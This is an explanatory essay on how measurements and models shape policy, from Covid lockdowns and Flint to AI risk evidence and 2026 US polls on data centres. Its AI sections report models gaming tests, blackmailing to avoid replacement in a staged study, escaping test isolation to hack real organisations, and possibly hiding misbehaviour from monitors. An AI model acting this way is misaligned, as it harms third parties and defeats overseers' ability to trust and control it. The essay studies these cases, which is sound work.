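On 12 March the UK knew of 590 cases, but later estimates put the number that day at 1,802. SAGE had better data when it met on 13 March, with the first figures from systematic hospital surveillance. At that meeting, Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans. They said no, which according to Ferguson they had never said at a SAGE meeting before. Two days later Vallance and the chief medical officer told Downing Street that the health service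 was a few weeks from being unable to cope.

How much time the government had depended on how fast the epidemic was growing:

Growth over t days = 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

According to *Epidemic interventions*, Imperial's model assumed that infections doubled every five days, while researchers in Manchester thought the doubling time was closer to three days. In a week, infections would multiply by about 2.6 at the slower rate and by about 5 at the faster one. The plan had been able to wait for the peak, but on either estimate very little time was now left.

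People were also thinking about Italy. On 13 March Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, proposed a plan that could go up to full lockdown "in time to stop Italy style collapse." BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a Downing Street whiteboard on which somebody had written "100,000+ people dying in corridors" beside a graph. Although the number came from a projection, the description of people dying in corridors sounds a lot like the news from Lombardy.

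Italy frightened people, and it also showed that a European democracy could order its citizens to stay at home. Ferguson had doubted such measures were feasible in Britain until northern Italy adopted them. As late as 21 February, he worried that Britain might be "bounced" into copying a policy he considered unsustainable.

*Follow the science?* credits both the outbreak in Lombardy and the Imperial model with changing policymakers' minds. They came too close together to separate their effects fully, but the timing shows that neither is a sufficient explanation alone. Italy announced a lockdown a week before the Imperial report came out, and Spain had also announced one by then, so governments could take this step without the report. But Italian hospitals had been in the news for days before Britain changed course, and ministers needed British data and a model to estimate when British wards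 would fill up. The projections probably showed ministers that their own plan would lead to the same outcome as in Italy, and the news from Italy made that easier to believe. The published report may have done more to justify the new policy than to cause it.

The argument about models continued after the epidemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's objection that this is a modelled figure presented as fact, and that it came from Ferguson's own team. Their doubt about its precision is reasonable, especially since many people were already staying at home by choice, which reduces the effect a lockdown could have. But infections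 were doubling every few days, so acting a week earlier would almost certainly have saved many lives.

### Comparing the cases

The American aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol need separate rows, because the evidence and the alternatives had changed so much in between.

| Case | Was harm already visible? | Was the measurement tied to bodies or places? | Was there a substitute? | Who opposed action? |
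|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Not in St. Louis | Yes, children's teeth | Yes, underground tests | Some senators, scientists and officers |
| Aerosol ban, 1978 | No | No | Yes, and a cheap one | CFC producers |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No, though instruments had found the hole | Yes, but to Antarctica | Expected within several years | CFC producers at first, and some European governments |
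| Flint, 2015 | Yes, brown water, but not the lead | Yes, homes and children's blood | Yes, the old supply | City and state officials |
| Covid-19, March 2020 | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, British hospitals | No | People in government who feared the economic and social costs |

The aerosol ban is the clearest example of policy that followed from a model alone, and it also cost the least. The British government accepted enormous costs in 2020, but only after its advisers said that hospitals were weeks from failing and it had seen this happen in another country. In the cases between these two, decision-makers could usually switch to something that let them carry on much as before. Measurements tied to children's bodies seem to help persuade officials or senators, though the ozone cases show that governments can act without them.

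Like Love Canal, these cases are famous because policy changed, so they cannot show how often measurements change policy. The features in the table may be just as common among failures such as radon, which has a test for each house and a known remedy. A fairer test would list all the serious warnings in some period and trace what happened to each one.

Flint's children had nearly three times as much lead in their blood almost a decade before the crisis, according to Mostafavi's *Study Examines Blood Lead Levels of Flint Children*, and levels had been falling since 2006 apart from two spikes. Some sceptics have used this decline to argue that the increase after the city switched its water supply did not justify an emergency. *Lead Poisoning in the 21st Century* (Hanna-Attisha, Lanphear and Landrigan, 2018) rejects that argument and warns that minimising the crisis makes it harder to prevent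 the next one. The later exposure could have been an emergency even if the earlier one was worse. But the much worse blood test results in 2006 led to no national scandal. Much of that earlier lead probably came from old paint, dust and soil, and had built up over decades in thousands of separate homes. In 2015 there was a recent decision to blame, and the city could reverse it by returning to its old water supplier.

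## What evidence do warnings about AI rest on?

Doctors had treated lead poisoning for generations when Mona Hanna-Attisha presented the blood tests of Flint's children, so nobody had to argue about whether lead harms children. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, such as an AI system killing very large numbers of people or permanently escaping human control. People who warn of one rely on trends in test scores, judgements about whether a system has crossed a danger threshold, experts' probabilities, staged experiments and, since July 2026, several break-ins at real organisations. Of these, test scores are the most abstract and the break-ins come closest to visible harm.

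### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with its chart of AI progress, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The horizon measures how difficult those tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. When AI models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person.

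METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

The number b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is 50%, whatever b is. With b equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task.

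*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

By early 2026, few of the tasks used to test AI were still too hard for the best models. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take people about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

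In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by finding a task's hidden answer instead of working it out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
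| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because only a few tasks are long enough to reveal the limits of such a capable model. Rescoring some of them moves the curve's 50% point by days, and leaving them out removes most of the useful data. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

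METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where a computer could not check the answer. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

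The trend is more trustworthy than any one model's score, because the doubling time does not change if every time horizon is too high by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. It found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which the available data cannot rule out.

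### How sceptics read the chart

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that a chart of software tasks does not measure general intelligence. Reliability matters a great deal to an employer, but less to a criminal who can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however. METR found that an earlier model, GPT-5, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third, so trying again could help only with the rest.

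Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to the work, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from AI companies. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI models. At OpenAI, the models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for faulty or ambiguous tasks. At Google, the figure was nine minutes. Extrapolating from the METR chart would have suggested 80% success on tasks more than 30 times longer.

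Progress on real work has still been fast, though Naam is probably right that the chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in an office. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming.

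### What crossing a threshold means

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, to judge whether it could cause serious harm. Developers compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined "High" capability as capability that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" capability as capability that could open new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework required safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability.

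Crossing a capability threshold is a reason for precautions, much like exceeding a legal limit for a solvent. It does not show that anyone will use the ability to do harm, that the model would do harm on its own, or that the safeguards would fail. Staying below the threshold does not prove that a model is safe either, because tests can miss abilities and developers interpret their own rules.

Evaluators can judge the catastrophic risk from a model to be low and still think it may have crossed a warning threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Outside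 evaluators do not always test against a threshold. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten working days, used five tasks and did not set out to check compliance with any threshold.

METR had much better access for its next study, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

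Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it. This need not contradict the smaller figure. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half went no faster, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

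Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would give competitors a roadmap for going faster, which would make the danger worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That may be a good reason, and Anthropic was far more open in inviting METR in than DuPont was about PFOA, but the public still has to take the most important part of the evidence on trust.

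### Why experts' probabilities differ so much

Researchers ask experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because capability tests don't provide one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control the AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the respondents evidently did not have a settled number in mind.

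Which experts are asked matters even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, debated for months. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Because the accuracy of these forecasts could not be checked until 2100, the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what others would say.

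In a later project by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks going through each other's arguments. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%.

Disagreement on this scale does not require anyone to be unreasonable. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger down into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

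- people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%)
- some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%)
- this leaves humanity as a whole without power (40%)
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%)

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

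Halving every number would give less than 0.1%, while setting them all at 90% would give 53%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The calculation also shows how little capability tests can settle. If tests proved that the first step would happen, the total would rise only from 5% to 8%, provided the other estimates stayed the same. Those estimates might change, since faster progress would leave less time to make the systems safe.

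Some experts were far more alarmed by November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls such short timescales unusual even among people who fear AI takeover. Much of the alarm followed METR's report on Anthropic, which contained redacted evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shares much of the worry but complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving. Experts, like residents given a risk figure, apparently found the claim easier to believe once someone independent had checked it.

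### Blackmail in an invented company

Other researchers put an AI model in a situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at invented companies. In the best-known version, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80% or more.

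Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the setup was artificial. They had closed off the gentler options and placed the compromising facts where a model could hardly miss them, and they knew of no such case in real use. The model may also have treated the scenario as a story. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was only acting out a story, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

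*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares such work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour, often without proper control conditions. The comparison fits the weaker AI studies. A demonstration with good controls can still show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

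Toxicologists face a similar objection to their high-dose animal tests, but they have rules for extrapolating from the results, and for some chemicals they can check the extrapolation against human cases. Nobody has a rule for predicting how an AI model will behave in an ordinary office from how it behaved in a test with a contrived email account.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that both results then count as bad news. METR answers that outsiders would need deep access to a company's systems to tell a safe model from one that hides its misbehaviour, which a short test before release does not provide.

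### The break-ins of 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, had probably hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

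The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles the cheating METR had recorded in June, except that the victim was a real company.

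On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Code from one model ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company reported a fourth case in September. That month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

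The known victims were organisations whose computers the agents had entered. The damage was real but far from catastrophic. Even in these cases, people needed records they could not see to understand what had happened. Hugging Face could tell that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI's investigation linked the break-in to AI agents. The public learned of Anthropic's cases only when the company announced them, more than three months after the earliest one.

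A sceptic can reasonably call these ordinary security failures, since people had told the agents to hack something and had not isolated them properly. But developers rely on that isolation when they test dangerous abilities, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If bad configuration was the whole problem, better isolation should end such cases. The sceptics' explanation will look much weaker if they continue in well-isolated tests.

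OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) grew by 77% between January and September, and the Hugging Face incident sped up that growth.

### Where the comparison with groundwater breaks down

Warnings about a solvent and about AI both begin with a measurement that most people cannot check. After that they have less in common.

| Step | Solvent in a town's water | AI catastrophe |
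|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Concentration in a well | Success on tests |
| Exposure | Everyone on that supply | Possibly everyone, whether or not they use AI |
| From exposure to harm | Animal experiments and studies of exposed people | Arguments, staged experiments and experts' estimates |
| Past victims | People who fell ill after higher exposure | None, though smaller incidents have occurred |

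A part per billion of TCE means the same thing in every laboratory, but an AI model's time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and how it treats cheating. Better tests could reduce this measurement problem. Exposure is harder to define, because a catastrophe could harm people who never used an AI system, and the danger depends on what companies let the systems do.

The largest gap is in the next step. The risk figure for the invented town could easily be wrong, but toxicologists know that a solvent such as TCE can cause cancer. The EPA classifies it as carcinogenic to humans, largely because of kidney cancer in people exposed to it. Nobody has an equivalent of the slope factor for an AI catastrophe. No study shows how much the probability of catastrophe rises when a time horizon doubles, or whether it rises at all if safeguards improve at the same rate.

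Someone who could read every redacted page and watch every agent at work would know much more about what AI systems can do, but would still have to argue about whether those capabilities lead to catastrophe. Sceptics are right that this step is speculative, because there are no past cases to draw on. The same lack of cases makes it just as hard to support a confident claim that the probability is low.

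Researchers can test parts of the chain without waiting for a disaster by measuring how often agents go beyond what people authorised, how often monitoring catches them and how quickly somebody stops them. Those measurements would replace some of the guesses in a calculation like Carlsmith's, though they would not give the probability of a catastrophe. AI companies currently hold most of the records.

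## Did public opinion change when AI incidents became visible in 2026?

Polls found plenty of concern about AI as early as 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their AI agents, but the best comparison of opinion before and after the break-ins shows almost no change. If people responded mainly to harm they can see, concern should have been low until the disclosures and risen afterwards. Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, grew much faster than concern about AI itself. In November, voters in dozens of American communities sided with limits on them.

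### Concern before there were incidents

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the jump came in the months when many people first tried it. In May 2023, leading researchers and company heads signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's results don't show how much each of these influenced people, or whether they were worried about extinction or jobs. People cannot have been reacting to AI agents breaking into companies, because that had not happened yet.

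Polls about humanity's survival also found widespread worry. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to the future of humanity. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, 46% said yes in April 2023 and 43% in mid-2025. So, at least as measured by polls, many people are concerned about abstract risks from AI.

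### The polls of September 2026

Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. Another 11% said the effect was positive, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer.

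The rise could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, then:

Margin of error of the change = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The August poll also came after the companies had disclosed the July break-ins, so even a real rise since August would be weak evidence of how people first reacted to the break-ins.

Quinnipiac University asked the same question in March and September, before and after the break-ins. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The figure had been 44% in April 2025, so most of the increase came before the incidents. This is the best test available, but it is imperfect because the break-in at Hugging Face did not obviously affect anybody's day-to-day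 life.

In the same September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is far above YouGov's 43%, but much of the difference is probably due to wording, since it is easier to be somewhat concerned about a potential threat than about the end of the human race. Even after the incidents, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

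A Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. If the 17% meant their answer literally, about 45 million American adults expect AI to destroy humanity. Most of them probably meant to express alarm, since few people seem to live as if they believed this.

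Support for slowing AI development also varied with the options each poll offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

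The largest change in 2026 was in opinion about data centres. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed building one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

| Question | Earlier results | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in 2023 | 43% in 2025 |
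| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025 | 53% in September 2026, little changed from March |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
| Oppose a data centre within three miles (POLITICO) | 28% in January 2026 | 50% in October 2026 |

### Warnings from inside the companies

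Even if concern had clearly risen, it would be hard to say how much the incidents contributed, because people in the AI industry were also issuing public warnings that month. In early September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. On 12 September, the day before Politico's pollsters began their interviews, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

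In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Like the Dutch dairy fund, executives who ask for limits on their own products are acting against their apparent interest. But 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so it is unclear how much weight they gave the companies' warnings.

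An election campaign was also under way, and candidates were criticising data centres almost daily. To isolate the effect of the break-ins, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question just before the disclosures in July and again before the September warnings. Even then, the effects of the incidents and the warnings would be hard to separate, because the incidents may have been one reason company leaders spoke out. Researchers could run an experiment in which they told a random half of participants about the break-ins, but by September many in the other half would already have heard about them.

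### How much AI mattered on election day

This worry did not make AI a leading issue for voters. In a Pew survey published in October, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote, while 44% said the same of AI, which ranked 11th out of 16 issues (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In an AP-NORC survey, about four in ten voters wanted Congress to make new laws on AI a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*).

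AI looks more important in the exit polls, but other issues mattered to more voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. Most voters called several issues crucial or major. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) puts the combined figure at 56% for AI and data centres, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

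Lundry, a pollster, also describes an experiment that suggests the 56% is too high. In late October the firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. People seem more likely to say an issue influenced them when the question assumes it did.

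In the same survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th out of 15. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably wanted a result like that, which is a reason to doubt it. There is less reason to doubt the experiment, because the same firm put both versions to similar voters at the same time.

Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". But Democrats did well generally that year, with voters unhappy about prices and the war in Iran. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI or data centre election was "just wish-casting."

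His group, the Chamber of Progress, sympathises with the technology industry, but other evidence also points to a modest effect on votes for candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Less than two weeks before the election, 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on the issue, according to POLITICO.

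### Counting the data centre votes

Some communities could vote directly on data centres. In two counts of these votes, the side that wanted limits won 46 out of 47, but the counts covered different sets of votes.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, as voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). That side had also won all six measures decided earlier in the year, bringing its total to 46 out of 47 by 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

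All 47 of Lundry's measures were on the ballot on 3 November, because the tracker his count comes from, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), leaves earlier votes out of its November total. So he counted six more measures for that day than Ballotpedia did. Sorting both lists into the same types suggests which types account for the extra six.

| Type of measure on 3 November | Bonatesta | Lundry |
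|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | 18 |
| Moratoriums | 3 | 7 |
| Advisory votes | 9 | 10 |
| Votes on a particular site or project | 6 | 6 |
| Rules on zoning or approval | 5 | 5 |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 47 |

All seven of Lundry's moratoriums were in Maine, where the secretary of state does not report results on local questions, so Ballotpedia may have missed a few small towns. The disagreement does not affect the conclusion.

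The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large developments of any kind. A data centre was already going ahead there, and the result could not affect it. The mayor said the requirements would cost too much for a town that size. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*, called Harwood the only place that approved data centres, although the town did not vote on one.

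Lundry counted roughly 260,000 votes across all 47 measures, well under 1% of the votes cast in the midterms. Many of these places voted because residents were angry enough to collect signatures, so a landslide there is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the country. The exit polls are better evidence, and they also found about three-quarters of voters opposed to a data centre in their community.

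### What the voters were rejecting

Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and voters who were uneasy about AI may have opposed them for that reason. Lundry found some support for this in the size of the majorities. The side that wanted limits averaged 79% in votes on particular projects and 78% on outright bans, but only 51% on general rules for zoning or approval that did not mention data centres. The differences are suggestive at best, because there were few measures of each type, and four of the six votes on projects were in one city, Wilmington, Ohio.

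Voters had mixed reasons for worrying about data centres. When TrueDot asked what worried them, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, including one who feared for the region's water reserves, and 15% mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise. Bills may have come first in TrueDot's survey partly because it offered them as an option.

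Distrust of AI evidently contributed to opposition to data centres. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. But a fight over a data centre could also have turned people against AI. Only about one voter in seven in TrueDot's survey gave AI harms as the reason, and that phrase could cover anything from lost jobs to extinction.

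Lundry himself thinks people were mainly voting on the cost of living. Unlike the price of groceries, a data centre is something people can vote down if they think it will raise their electricity bill. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new data centre in their area to raise their bill.

Stockton University found that people in New Jersey were more opposed to data centres closer to home. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. Noise, water and the loss of farmland explain this pattern better than electricity prices do. Nearby towns usually share a grid, so a ban in one town may do little for prices if the project moves to the next.

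Other opponents seem to have cared most about who made the decision. Kristin Wade, who works in technology, helped collect signatures against a planned nine-building data centre campus in Coweta County, Georgia. She told CBS News Atlanta (*Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, 2026) that data centres were necessary but the county should not have rezoned rural conservation land for this one. In Wilmington, voters overturned all four of the council's rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In TrueDot's survey, more people said their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the facilities themselves (23%).

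Local control is unlikely to have been voters' main motive everywhere. If it had been, rules that guaranteed them a say should have been at least as popular as bans. But Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on large developments with only 55%, and Harwood turned down public hearings. Rural voters may dislike zoning rules for other reasons, so these results don't rule out local control as a motive.

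The ballots also limited what people could express. None of the measures concerned AI systems, how fast companies should develop them or who should test them. A voter who feared rogue agents and a voter who was tired of construction noise could each express that only by voting against the building. The results therefore cannot show that people care more about data centres than about AI catastrophe.

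Many of these voters were also responding to predicted harm, since most of the data centres they rejected did not exist yet. The noise and heavy water use were forecasts, like the higher bills that Texans expected. This resembles the response to arsenic in Bangladesh more than a reaction to visible harm. The danger was tied to a specific place, and voters gave up very little by voting against it. Data centres also fit much of Sandman's list of sources of outrage, since they are industrial and often seem imposed on the neighbours by a company they distrust. And this time the residents had the advantage in organising that Olson describes, because each household beside the site had a lot to lose.

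### What governments did next

National policy on AI systems remained largely voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. In Quinnipiac's poll, released the next day, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

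The binding rules that state and local governments imposed were on data centres. New York's governor approved a one-year moratorium on new projects. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing permits, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has promised a full moratorium. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) predicts stricter rules after the elections. In September, the US House voted to ask states to consider protecting customers from higher power bills, but the legislation failed in the Senate.

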